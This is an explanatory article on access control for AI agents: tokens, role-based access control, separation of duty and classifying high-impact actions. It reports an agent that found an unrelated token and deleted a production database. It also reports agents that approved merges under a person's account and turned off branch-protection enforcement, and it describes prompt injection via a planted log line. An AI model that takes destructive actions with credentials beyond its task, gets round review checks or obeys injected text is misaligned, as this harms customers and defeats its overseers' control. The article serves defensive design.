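# Access control for AI agents: elevated roles for high-impact actions, and service accounts versus human credentials

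## How a system decides whether an AI agent may act

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may perform which operations on which data and machines. It developed alongside shared computers, whose users were not all meant to have the same authority, and now protects nearly every mailbox, bank account and company server. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. It might read an error log, restart a server, read the log again and then edit a file, without a person choosing the steps. Agents usually reach servers and files through the same interfaces as people and ordinary programs, so the same controls apply to them.

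*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a programmer largely writes out the sequence of operations in conventional software beforehand, whereas an agent can work out its own sequence from the task and from whatever it reads along the way. Whoever sets an agent's permissions therefore cannot tell from the code what the agent will need or what it will try to do.

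### The path of a tool call

A hypothetical software company has a release agent that installs new versions of its product on the servers that run it. A server in staging, the test copy of the product that customers never see, has stopped responding, and an engineer asks the agent to get it working again.

The program around the model supplies a list of tools, with a name, a description and an argument format for each. The model outputs a structured request, such as the tool "restart" with the argument "staging". This request is only text. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers. The surrounding program reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

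The surrounding program usually sends a request over the network to the service that controls the staging server. It attaches a credential, the secret or signed token by which a principal proves its identity. A principal is a person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls it "the unit of accountability", and a system's records of who did what can be no more specific than its list of principals.

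The credential is very often a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describe the standard way to send one, which is a single line in the request containing the word "Bearer" and a string of characters. The sender does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key, so a stolen copy of the string, or one left in a forgotten file on a laptop, works as well as the original. Jones and Hardt advise against putting the token in a web address because servers tend to log addresses. The token in their sample response expires after an hour.

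Many agents now send such requests through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. The agent's program acts as the client, a separate authorization server issues access tokens, and the server that offers the tools accepts requests that carry those tokens. Each company still has to decide what a token should allow, because the protocol only standardizes how tokens are sent.

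When the restart request arrives, the receiving service checks which principal the credential belongs to (authentication) and whether that principal has permission for this operation on this object (authorization). A permission is the approval to perform one operation on one object or class of objects. Jones and Hardt give failures of the two checks separate error codes. The service returns a 401 when it does not accept the proof of identity, as when the token has expired or its issuer has revoked it. It returns a 403 when the token is valid but does not cover the requested operation. An agent that receives a 401 may only need a fresh token, while a 403 means that somebody would have to grant it more authority.

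If no rule mentions the operation, the safe default is to refuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this default because a mistake in a list of permitted operations tends to block someone, who complains, so the mistake is found quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden ones tends to let someone through unnoticed.

If both checks succeed, the service restarts the server and sends back a confirmation, which the program passes to the model. The service received only the token, the operation and the target, not the engineer's message or the model's reasons.

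### Why an instruction is not access control

Companies commonly put written rules for an agent, such as "Never delete production data", in its system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's request. Such a rule helps steer what the model proposes, but it is not sent to the storage service. If the model proposes a deletion anyway and the program attaches a token with permission to delete, the service deletes the data.

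Something close to this happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the event to April 24, 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, writes that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the disk space that holds a database. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token so that a command-line tool could add and remove web domains. The agent's single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider, deleted the production database in nine seconds, along with the backups stored on the same volume.

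Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agreed that the request carried valid authentication and that the service therefore treated it like any command from a person or a pipeline (an automated sequence of steps, such as testing and deploying software). Crane blamed Railway for the token, saying the company offered no way to limit one to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, but conceded that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token for the whole account. Even by his description, a project-level token limits where its holder can act but does little to limit which operations the holder can perform there. Railway later recovered the data.

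The case is weaker evidence about instructions than Crane suggested. The rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. It did not mention storage volumes. Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, but a model's explanation of its earlier output is just more generated text and poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The incident does establish that the token could delete a production volume and that no written rule could change that.

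PocketOS had no attacker, but an attacker can exploit an agent through prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that steers it as if the text were an instruction from its user. Tool results enter the same stream of text as the user's words, and the model has to infer which parts are instructions and which are information. Someone who can write to the staging server's log, which the release agent reads as part of its job, might plant a line saying that the storage volume is corrupt and that the approved remedy is to delete it. Kim and colleagues call this indirect injection because the attacker never talks to the agent. In direct injection, the attacker appends text to the user's own input.

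*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares better instructions with enforcement outside the model. Uppala built a registry of 507 tools and wrote 200 tasks designed to lead a model to pick a tool outside its assigned area. With no guidance, three models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of the tasks. When the prompt listed every permitted tool and forbade the rest, the rate fell to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. In one task, a user claimed to be the chief financial officer and told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and Haiku selected the refund tool. Across tasks with such claims of rank, Haiku picked a forbidden tool 96% of the time without the list and 22% with it.

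These percentages probably overstate the danger for a good current model, because all three models are small and the test made them choose a tool every time. In a separate run, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the written list to guide them, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of these, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Instructions can therefore work very well on one model and badly on another, and a company that switches models may not learn how well they work on the new one until something goes wrong.

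In Uppala's third condition, an intermediary program called a proxy sat between the model and the tools. It removed forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it and checked each call again as it passed through. The rate of forbidden selections was 0% by construction, so it isn't evidence about the models. Uppala acknowledges that the rate stays at 0% only while the tool registry and the issuer of the agents' tokens are trustworthy.

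*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports 509 logged cases in which a model executed an action based on a forged claim. In 25 of them, the model had stated in the same response that the claim was forged. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not act after spotting a forgery, but no defense written into the prompt worked across all the models tested.

Instructions still help. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites an incident report in which the production system prompt and surrounding software could cut agents' measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the paper argues that such controls only lower the rate of harmful actions. Suppose an instruction reduces wrongful deletions from one in 100 tool calls to one in 10,000. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would then propose one wrongful deletion every ten days instead of ten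 a day. A service that grants the agent no permission to delete would refuse them all, unless the agent obtained a token that allowed deletion, as one did at PocketOS.

### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which apply directly to AI agents. The first is least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. In their airline example, a human reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but cannot print a list of everyone on a flight, because his job does not require it. Someone who tricks him or steals his password therefore cannot use his access to get the list. Least privilege also shortens investigations, because fewer users and programs could have misused any given privilege.

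Complete mediation, the second principle, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Suppose a manager withdraws the release agent's permission to deploy to staging at 10:00. A service that looked up the permission at 9:55 and saved the answer would still allow a deployment at 10:05. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore distrusted any scheme that saves earlier answers to gain speed. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification partly follows the principle by requiring a client to send its token with every request, even within one session. Whether the server detects the manager's change depends on the type of token. Jones and Hardt allow a token that refers to a record of its permissions, which the service can check on each request. They also allow a token that contains digitally signed permissions, and a service that relies on the signature alone will keep accepting the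 old permissions until the token expires.

Least privilege and complete mediation are both harder to apply to agents. Least privilege depends on knowing what a job requires, and Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, observe that an agent may choose among several plans for the same job, each with different requirements. An assistant preparing a report could process the records on the company's own machines or send them to an outside service, and only the second plan needs permission to disclose them. Complete mediation is harder because one call can set off effects in other services, where the original check no longer applies. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings and held that a violation should prompt a careful look at the design. That seems the right way to apply them to agents, since a minimal set of permissions may not exist until the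 agent has settled on a plan.

### The release agent and its permissions

The invented company has three environments: test, where engineers try out changes; staging; and production, which customers use. In each, a principal might perform five operations: read logs, deploy (install a new version), restart a server, delete a storage volume, or change roles (named sets of permissions). Five operations in three environments make 15 permissions.

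Dana, an engineer, holds 14 of them, all except changing roles in production. The release agent needs seven for its routine work: reading logs in every environment, and deploying and restarting in test and staging. The table marks which permissions Dana holds and which the agent needs.

| Operation | Test | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Dana, agent | Dana, agent | Dana, agent |
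| Deploy | Dana, agent | Dana, agent | Dana |
| Restart | Dana, agent | Dana, agent | Dana |
| Delete a storage volume | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Change roles | Dana | Dana | Neither |

The quickest way to get the agent running is to give it Dana's token. Every service will then authenticate the agent as Dana and allow it all 14 operations, seven more than its routine work needs. The extra operations include deleting the production volume, so the agent could delete it if it followed the planted line in the staging log. The storage service's records would then show that Dana deleted the volume.

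If the agent has its own token with only the seven routine permissions, the system rejects the same deletion request with a 403. But the agent can no longer finish a release, because that requires deploying to production. Either Dana performs that last step herself every time, or the agent must at some point hold an eighth permission, to deploy to production, and someone has to decide when to grant and revoke it. The company therefore has to decide which permissions the agent should have at a given moment and under whose identity it should hold them.

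## Roles and permissions

Role-based access control assigns permissions to a role and the role to principals, so the company doesn't have to grant the release agent's seven routine permissions one by one to every agent it adds. If the company ran 20 agents doing the same routine work, direct grants would take 140 entries (20 × 7). A role would take 27, with seven to define it and 20 to assign it. When the work changes, an administrator edits the role once instead of updating each agent's permissions.

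The *RBAC Library*, a reading list kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a 1992 conference paper by Ferraiolo and Kuhn as the original account of role-based access control (RBAC). *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) set out a family of models ranging from a minimal one to one with hierarchies and constraints. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) combined this work into a draft standard, which became the American standard INCITS 359 in 2004.

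### The formal model

The model starts from sets of users, roles, operations and objects. In the company's 15 permissions, the three environments serve as the objects. Two relations connect the sets:

- UA, the user assignment, is a set of pairs (user, role). The pair (release agent, routine) means that the agent may take on the routine role.
- PA, the permission assignment, is a set of pairs (permission, role). The pair (deploy in staging, routine) means that the routine role includes that permission.

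Both relations are many-to-many, so a user can have several roles and two roles can share a permission.

Users do not exercise all their roles all the time. They open a session, which belongs to a single user, and activate some of the roles that UA gives them. The permissions of a session s are

permissions(s) = ⋃ assigned_permissions(r), taken over every role r active in s.

The symbol ⋃ stands for union, so the session has every permission that belongs to at least one active role.

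The company gives the release agent two roles. The routine role has the seven permissions for everyday work. The production-deployer role has two permissions, one for deploying in production and one for restarting there in case a new version fails to start. A session has the permissions of whichever roles are active, so it has nine when both are. The other six of the 15 permissions are for deleting a storage volume and changing roles in each of the three environments. Neither role includes them, so the agent can't delete the production volume even with both roles active.

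The model is useful here because it distinguishes having a role from activating it. Sandhu and colleagues point out that a member of a powerful role can leave it inactive until a task requires it.

### When the user is an agent

Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being for simplicity, but add that the concept could extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents". The 1996 paper contains nearly the same remark. UA and PA need no change for agents, since a pair such as (release agent, routine) works exactly like (Dana, engineer), but the treatment of sessions is harder to apply to them.

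People have few sessions open at once, while an agent can run in dozens of copies. Sandhu and colleagues imagined a user with a different session in each window of a workstation. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes software development at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead of a three-person engineering team. His machine held 2,172 files from coding-agent sessions active between September 14 and October 16, about 66 a day. "Session" here means a run of a coding program, which could itself open a session in the formal sense.

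The formula for permissions covers one session at a time. If one copy of the release agent has the routine role active and another has the production-deployer role active, the agent has nine permissions in total, though neither session has all nine. To know what the agent can do at a given moment, an administrator therefore has to combine the permissions of all its open sessions. The 1996 model also allows a limit on how many sessions a user can have open, which seems more useful for agents than for people.

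The other difficulty is who decides when to activate a role. In the basic 1996 model, the user does. A pipeline's programmer decides in advance, but the release agent's model would decide during the work, perhaps just after reading the planted line in the staging log. If the agent can activate the production-deployer role whenever it likes, keeping the role inactive protects the company from accidents in which the agent uses a permission it didn't intend to use, but not from a plan that includes activating the role. The decision has to be made outside the agent's model, for instance by a person who approves each activation.

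### Role hierarchies

Roles often share permissions. Suppose the company adds a monitoring agent that only reads logs. The company could define a log-reader role with the three log permissions and make the routine role senior to it. The routine role would then inherit those three permissions and add four of its own, for the same total of seven.

Ferraiolo and colleagues write r₁ ≽ r₂ when r₁ is senior to r₂. Role r₁ then has every permission of r₂, and every user of r₁ is also an authorized user of r₂. The relation is a partial order, meaning that each role inherits from itself, a role inherits whatever its junior roles inherit, and two different roles cannot inherit from each other. In some pairs, neither role inherits from the other.

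Inheritance saves work, but a change to a junior role also affects every role that inherits from it. If an administrator gives the log-reader role access to customer records, the release agent gets that access too, even though nobody changed the routine role. It would also be a mistake to make the production-deployer role senior to the routine role merely because it seems more important. Under the 2001 draft, activating a senior role may also activate its juniors, depending on the system. On a system where it does, the company could no longer open a session with only the two production permissions.

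Companies tend to model role hierarchies on their lines of authority, but Sandhu and colleagues recognized that senior people should not always inherit the permissions of the roles below them. Test engineers, for example, might want to keep unfinished work from a project supervisor. Their solution was a private role, which has no role above it, so no other role inherits its permissions. The company can make its approver role, whose members approve production releases, private in the same way, so that nobody gets it by being assigned a different role.

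### Static and dynamic separation of duty

An administrator could still assign the approver role to the release agent, which could then approve its own releases. Separation of duty is meant to prevent this. According to Ferraiolo and colleagues, its purpose is to ensure that serious errors and fraud require several people to collude.

Static separation of duty restricts which roles a user can be assigned. Each constraint is a pair (role set, n), where n is at least 2, and no user may have n or more roles from the set. In the draft's example, a purchasing function has four roles and no one may have three of them, so the pair would be (the four purchasing roles, 3). The company adopts the constraint ({production-deployer, approver}, 2). Since the agent has the production-deployer role, the system will reject any attempt to make it an approver.

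This does not guarantee that the agent will never be an approver. An administrator could remove its production-deployer role on Monday and assign the approver role on Tuesday without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the company can use what Sandhu and colleagues call a prerequisite role, which a user must have before receiving another. If the approver role requires an employee role, and only the personnel department assigns that role, then no agent can become an approver, whatever other roles it has.

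Role hierarchies complicate the static rule. Suppose someone creates a release-manager role senior to both the production-deployer and approver roles and assigns it to the agent. The agent then inherits both exclusive roles without being directly assigned either. The 2001 draft therefore applies the rule to all authorized users of a role, including those who inherit it, so the system rejects the assignment. For the same reason, two roles in one chain cannot belong to the same static set. Every user of the senior role is also an authorized user of the junior one, so with n = 2 the senior role could never have a member.

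Dynamic separation of duty uses the same kind of pair but restricts activation, so no session may have n or more of the roles active at once. In the draft's example, a cashier supervisor acknowledges corrections to an open cash drawer. One person may hold both the cashier and supervisor roles, but to act as supervisor they must first drop the cashier role, which forces the drawer closed.

The company could apply ({routine, production-deployer}, 2) to its agent, whose sessions would then have either seven permissions or two. This would be awkward, because the agent needs to read production logs to see whether a deployment worked. The constraint would also achieve less than it does for the cashier. When the agent drops the routine role, it can no longer read logs, but the lines it has already read stay in the model's context, where a planted instruction can still influence how the agent uses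 its production permissions. Starting a fresh session would clear the context, unless someone passes a summary of the log along with the task. The company decides to let both roles be active during a release.

The definition also has a gap that matters more for agents than for people. The draft's prose mentions restrictions "within or across" a user's sessions, but its formal definition checks each session separately, so two copies of the agent could each activate one of the roles in separate sessions without violating it. A company that relies on dynamic separation for an agent should check whether its system counts roles across all of the agent's sessions.

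### One person on both sides of an approval

Suppose Dana has the approver role, and the company applies its approval rule to engineers too. She may deploy a release to production only if someone else has approved it. She asks the agent to prepare and deploy a change, the agent requests approval, and she grants it. The agent has the production-deployer role and Dana has the approver role, so no user has both, and the principal that approved the release differs from the one that deployed it. The system detects no violation, even though Dana both requested the change and approved it.

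Sandhu and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that separation-of-duties controls work only if user identifiers correspond one-to-one with human beings, so the controls fail when one person has two accounts. An agent that acts on a person's request can serve as that second account, even if it is properly registered under its own name.

Dana's approval has some value, because she didn't write the change and may well notice a mistake the agent made. But it can't protect the company from her own misjudgment or dishonesty, as a second person was supposed to do.

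More role constraints can't easily enforce a rule that Dana may approve other people's releases but not her own. Static and dynamic separation of duty restrict pairs of roles, while this rule compares who requested a particular release with who is approving it. Sandhu and colleagues placed control over sequences of operations outside role-based access control, as something to build on top of it. The system needs a record of who asked the agent for the change, and a rule that checks the approver against that record.

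GitHub, where programmers store code and review each other's changes, has such a rule. A programmer proposes a change as a pull request, and a project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges it into the main code. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can also open pull requests. In July 2025, GitHub did not let people approve pull requests they had started by assigning a task to Copilot. By May 2026, they could approve them, but their approval did not count toward the required number. *Review output from Copilot* now says that the reviewer's approval won't count and that another reviewer must approve, without repeating that this applies to the person who requested the work. If Dana's project required one approval, her own approval of the change she had requested would not meet the requirement.

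This works because GitHub can identify who made the request. GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) describes a smaller feature that uses the same link between requester and agent. It lists the developer who asked for a change together with Copilot. That link is missing when an agent works through a person's account.

Manji's agents worked that way. His team required an approval from an account other than the author's. From October 3 until his study ended on October 16, all 263 merges into the main code met this rule, not counting those from an automated updater. For 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent session using Manji's own account. Some of these approvals passed on a decision he had made, and others he had left to agents instructed to review critically, but he kept no record of which was which. GitHub recorded them all as ordinary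 approvals by Manji, the technical lead. This is one small company reporting on itself, so the percentage is weak evidence about other companies. The case does show that a team can follow a separation rule on every merge and still be unable to establish whether a second person made the decision.

The same account could also administer the rules that protected the main code, and for a few days before October 3, agents turned enforcement off around individual merges. The 1996 model guards against this by keeping the permissions to change users, roles and assignments in separate administrative roles. For the same reason, the release agent's roles contain no permission to change roles. An agent that can edit UA or PA can give itself any other permission, unless a constraint it cannot edit prevents it.

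The company bans agents from approving changes, but others now allow it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an approval from Copilot's reviewer can count toward the required number. Administrators have to turn this on, and can restrict it to certain files. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), Anthropic's product approves routine changes under a policy that the team writes in plain language, and it sends the rest to a person. With the right settings, a change can go from proposal to merged code without human involvement. Anthropic reports that its own developers more than doubled the number of pull requests they merged between June and September, and that the proportion they later reverted fell by over 40%, but nobody has independently checked these figures.

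A coding agent and a reviewing agent with separate accounts satisfy static separation of duty, but how much this helps depends on how independent the agents are. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests, to make collusion less likely. Two agents built on the same model may overlook the same error, and an instruction planted in the code could steer both. An agent's review therefore seems better used as an extra check before a person's approval than as a replacement for that approval, at least for changes that could do serious damage.

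### Lists, attributes and capabilities

Roles are one of several ways to express who may do what. The table shows how four mechanisms would handle the release agent's production deployment.

| Mechanism | What determines access | The production deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Access-control list | A list attached to each object, with the principals that may use it and how | Production's list contains the release agent, with permission to deploy |
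| Role | The roles active in the session | The agent has the production-deployer role active |
| Attribute-based rule | Conditions on facts about the requester, the object and the circumstances | A release agent may deploy a version that has passed its tests |
| Capability | A reference or token that both identifies an object and carries authority over it | The agent presents a token for deploying one version to production |

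An access-control list makes it easy to see who can use production, but finding everything the release agent can use means checking every object's list in the company. Sandhu and colleagues make the same point about Unix groups. An administrator can look up a group's members in two files, but usually has to search the entire file system to learn what the group can access. A role's members and permissions should be about equally easy to find. That is valuable when an agent misbehaves and someone must quickly work out what it could have reached.

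Attribute-based rules can account for conditions that change between requests, such as whether a version passed its tests. They are harder to review in advance because what an agent is allowed to do depends on facts that aren't known until it makes the request.

Capabilities suit delegation because an agent that starts a second agent for part of a job can pass on a narrower version of its own authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns, however, that a capability for an entire email service still allows too much, and favors capabilities tied to a single call, a specific object and a limited time. The bearer token at PocketOS also gave authority over far more than the web domains its owner had in mind.

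The same paper adds rules based on relationships, such as letting an agent edit a document because the agent works for the document's owner. It concludes that no single access control model fits agents and recommends combining them, with roles for broad permissions and attributes for the circumstances of each call.

### Fixed roles and changing tasks

Many researchers doubt that roles suit agents. Roles are designed for jobs that stay much the same, while an agent may receive a different task every few minutes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a support assistant, whose permissions ought to vary with the user, the customer relationship, the state of the support ticket and the sensitivity of the data. If each of these had only three possible values, covering every combination would take 81 roles (3⁴). An administrator who doesn't want to maintain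 that many will create one role that covers all the cases, and the assistant will have far more access than most tickets require.

In *SoK*, a survey of more than 200 papers on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) object that roles don't reflect changes in how far an agent can be trusted. An agent that has just read a malicious web page deserves less trust than it did a minute earlier, but its role is the same. They call for authorization that adapts to risk as the agent works.

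Companies can derive roles for people by looking for patterns in the permissions employees already have, a technique called role mining. *PRISM* (2026) notes that a newly deployed agent has no such history. It instead tests which tools each class of task needs, groups the results into roles, and trains a program to choose a role from the task description before the work begins. On 325 tasks with 160 tools, this cut the permissions per role by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of the tasks. It correctly predicted whether a tool was necessary 88.7% of the time. A wrong prediction could stop the release agent halfway through a release because it lacks a permission, or give it a permission to delete that it doesn't need.

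Defenders of roles can reply that the objection rests on confusing the roles an agent has with the permissions it can use at a given moment. Those permissions can already vary between sessions, depending on which roles are active. The release agent has the same two roles all year, but its sessions have seven permissions on most days and nine during a release. Attributes can narrow an agent's permissions further without adding roles. The support assistant could have one role and a condition limiting it to the records of the customer on the current ticket, which would replace many of the 81 combinations.

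*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the arrangement as two layers. The role sets the upper bound of an agent's access, and restrictions for the current task narrow it while the agent works. A model can propose these restrictions based on the task, even though this is somewhat experimental, because the role limits the damage if the proposal is bad. *MetaPermit* (2026) notes that policies written by a language model can differ from one run to the next for similar tasks, which makes this limit important. Even if the task restrictions fail, the release agent's role limits it to nine of the 15 permissions.

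This reply is convincing for an agent whose work has clear limits, like the release agent. It is weaker for a general assistant that might handle travel bookings in the morning and payroll in the afternoon, because an upper bound wide enough for all its tasks excludes very little. It is probably better to split such an assistant into several agents, each with its own role, or to grant it roles only for the length of a task.

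Even a well-defined agent will sometimes need a permission that nobody anticipated. Zhou and Zhang observe that both an agent's course of action and the conditions for permission can change while it is working. When that happens, the service will refuse a legitimate request, and somebody will be tempted to add the missing permission to the role permanently. After a year of such additions, the role may be as broad as the critics feared, unless the company also removes permissions the agent has stopped using.

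## Which actions count as high-impact

The release agent's two roles limit it to nine of the company's 15 permissions, but mistakes with some of the nine do far more harm than mistakes with others. Restarting the staging server by mistake takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time, while deploying a faulty version to production may leave every customer unable to use the product. Deploying to production is therefore a high-impact action, meaning one that is hard to undo, affects many people or systems, or changes who controls a system. The company wants the agent to do routine work unattended but to meet extra conditions, such as a person's approval, before a high-impact action, so it has to decide in advance which permissions allow high-impact actions.

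### Five tests

The company asks five questions about each operation:

- Can someone undo it? A restarted server is usually back within a minute, while deleted data comes back only if another copy exists.
- How much does it reach? It may affect one test server or every customer.
- Does it leave the organization? Once outsiders have received a payment, an email or a published file, the company may need their cooperation to get it back.
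- Does it change permissions or logs? A new permission makes further actions possible, and a deleted log makes them harder to trace.
- How fast does it take effect? If a change spreads over a day, somebody can stop it halfway.

A bad answer to any of the first four questions can make an action high-impact on its own. Speed alone doesn't make an action high-impact, since restarting a test server is fast and harmless, but it makes the other problems worse because nobody has time to intervene.

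| Permissions | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Speed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs in all three environments (3) | Nothing changes | Whatever the logs reveal | Immediate | Routine |
| Deploy and restart in test and staging (4) | Yes | Engineers | Minutes | Routine |
| Deploy and restart in production (2) | Usually | Every customer | Minutes | High-impact |
| Delete a volume in test and staging (2) | Only if another copy exists | Usually engineers | Seconds | Depends on the volume |
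| Delete a volume in production (1) | Only if another copy exists | Every customer | Seconds | High-impact |
| Change roles in all three environments (3) | The assignment, but not what someone did with it | Everything the new role allows | Immediate | High-impact, because it changes permissions |

The agent's routine role contains only the seven routine permissions, so it can stay active all day. Both permissions in the production-deployer role are high-impact, though restarting is a close call because one restart interrupts customers only briefly. None of the 15 permissions lets the agent send money or messages outside the company. If the engineers later let the agent email customers about each release, they would have to classify that operation too.

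"High-impact AI" has a different meaning in US federal guidance. The Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies the term to uses of AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, for instance on people's rights or safety. A system that screens benefit claims could be high-impact under this definition even though most of its individual actions only read a file. A release agent that can delete a production database might fall outside the definition.

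### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 was high-impact by three of the five tests, because it was hard to undo, affected every customer and took nine seconds. The founder and the hosting provider agree on most of the facts but disagree about the backups.

In Crane's account, the agent was running in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, on a Friday afternoon. After finding the token for web domains, it sent Railway one volumeDelete request with the identifier of the production volume. Railway's service did not ask for confirmation or warn that the volume contained production data. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, the car-rental companies had no record of the people arriving at their counters to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation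 emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Crane wrote this before the outcome was known, and early press reports such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* repeated his account of a three-month gap. On April 27 he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described it as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, said the customer had all its data again. These statements come from the two companies involved, but the companies had been in open dispute and now agreed. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane had feared, although his customers had lost a working weekend.

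Abdelwahab accepts that the request deleted the volume immediately. He says the deletion also spread to the backups' records, which made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. He does not say which copy the recovered data came from. Crane had reason to think the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation warned that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

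In August, Railway (2025) had introduced a 48-hour grace period for this kind of mistake, during which a customer could restore a deleted volume with one click. But it applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their servers. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer called antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong volume with the same volumeDelete request. A Railway employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent, so at least some of Railway's staff knew about the gap before the agent's deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) then announced the 48-hour delay for these requests as well.

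The table shows which test each missing safeguard would have improved.

| Missing safeguard | Test | Likely effect at PocketOS | Railway's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion for direct requests | Undoing, speed | Crane restores the volume himself within 48 hours | Added the delay |
| Backups that outlast the volume | Undoing | Crane restores a recent backup | Delayed the deletion of backups too |
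| Token limited to staging | Reach | The service refuses to delete a production volume | Already offered such tokens, and promised to make the choice clearer |
| Token limited to web domains | Reach | The service refuses to delete any volume | Announced no such token |
| Confirmation that the agent can't give itself | Speed | A person has a chance to stop the deletion | Chose a delay instead |

Limiting the token's operations would probably have mattered more than limiting it to one environment. Web domains usually point to production, so an environment token for managing them might well have been a production token. The agent could have found that token in the same file and used it to delete the same volume. Railway's *Public API* offers limits on operations only through OAuth, where an app receives the permissions a user approves.

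### When the impact depends on the arguments

The customer antjanlaban, who did not mention using an AI agent, had two volumes attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting. Deleting the spare volume would have been a reasonable repair, but deleting the other destroyed the company's production data. Both requests would have used the same operation and needed the same permission, differing only in the volume's identifier.

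The release agent's company has this problem with its two unclassified permissions. One staging volume might contain scratch data that a script can recreate in five minutes, while another contains the only copy of records a customer sent for a trial. If the company treated every deletion as high-impact, its engineers would spend much of their time approving harmless ones and would probably stop reading the requests.

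One option is to let owners label storage volumes as disposable and to treat deleting any unlabeled volume as high-impact. The agent must not be able to edit the labels, or it could mark a volume as disposable and then delete it. Labels also go out of date when somebody saves something important on a volume labeled disposable. Where possible, the storage service should check the volume's current state when the request arrives, including whether a running server is using it and whether another copy exists.

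### Many small actions

Suppose production runs on ten servers, each of which takes a minute to restart. If the agent restarts them one after another, capacity drops by a tenth for ten minutes, and customers may not notice. If it restarts all ten at once, the product is offline for a minute. A rule applied to each request separately can't distinguish between these cases, because the requests are the same in both.

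Limits on the number of requests are only a partial remedy, because services often set them to prevent overload. Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 50 requests per second and 10,000 per hour. At that rate, an agent could send requests to restart all ten of a company's production servers in a fifth of a second. The company needs to limit the effect instead, such as by allowing no more than two production servers to be restarting at any time. The limit has to apply across all copies of the agent combined, since five copies that each restart two servers would also take the company's product offline.

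Limits on the size of a single action have a similar weakness. If a database service requires approval to delete more than 100 records, an agent that is refused permission to delete 500 may send five requests to delete 100 each. The agent may not be trying to evade the rule, since splitting a large job into batches is ordinary programming practice. The service should add up deletions over an hour or a day and require approval when the total passes the threshold.

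### Permissions that yield other permissions

A program running on a server often needs its own permissions, for example to read a database. Cloud providers let customers attach an identity with those permissions to the server, and any program running there can use it. A person or agent that can choose what runs on the server can therefore use those permissions too.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, calls attaching such an identity "passing a role". In its example, Alice isn't allowed to use Amazon's storage service. But if she can pass another service a role that includes storage permissions, that service can act on the storage for her. AWS therefore requires a separate permission, PassRole, which administrators can restrict to particular roles and receiving services. AWS advises against letting anyone pass every role, because that could allow "unintended privilege escalation".

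Google Cloud has a similar permission called actAs. Its *Roles for service account authentication* explains that a principal needs this permission to attach a service account (a non-human account created for a program) to a server. Google Cloud acknowledges that some of its services used to let users attach service accounts without actAs, which could give those users "elevated, non-obvious permissions".

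These checks run when someone attaches an identity. The release agent deploys to servers that already have an identity, so it may never encounter the check. Google Cloud warns about this for pipelines, where a user who can modify a pipeline may be able to use its service account's permissions without being allowed to act as that account directly.

An administrator can estimate what the agent can really do by adding the permissions it can get through others. Let P(a) be the permissions assigned to principal a. Its effective permissions are

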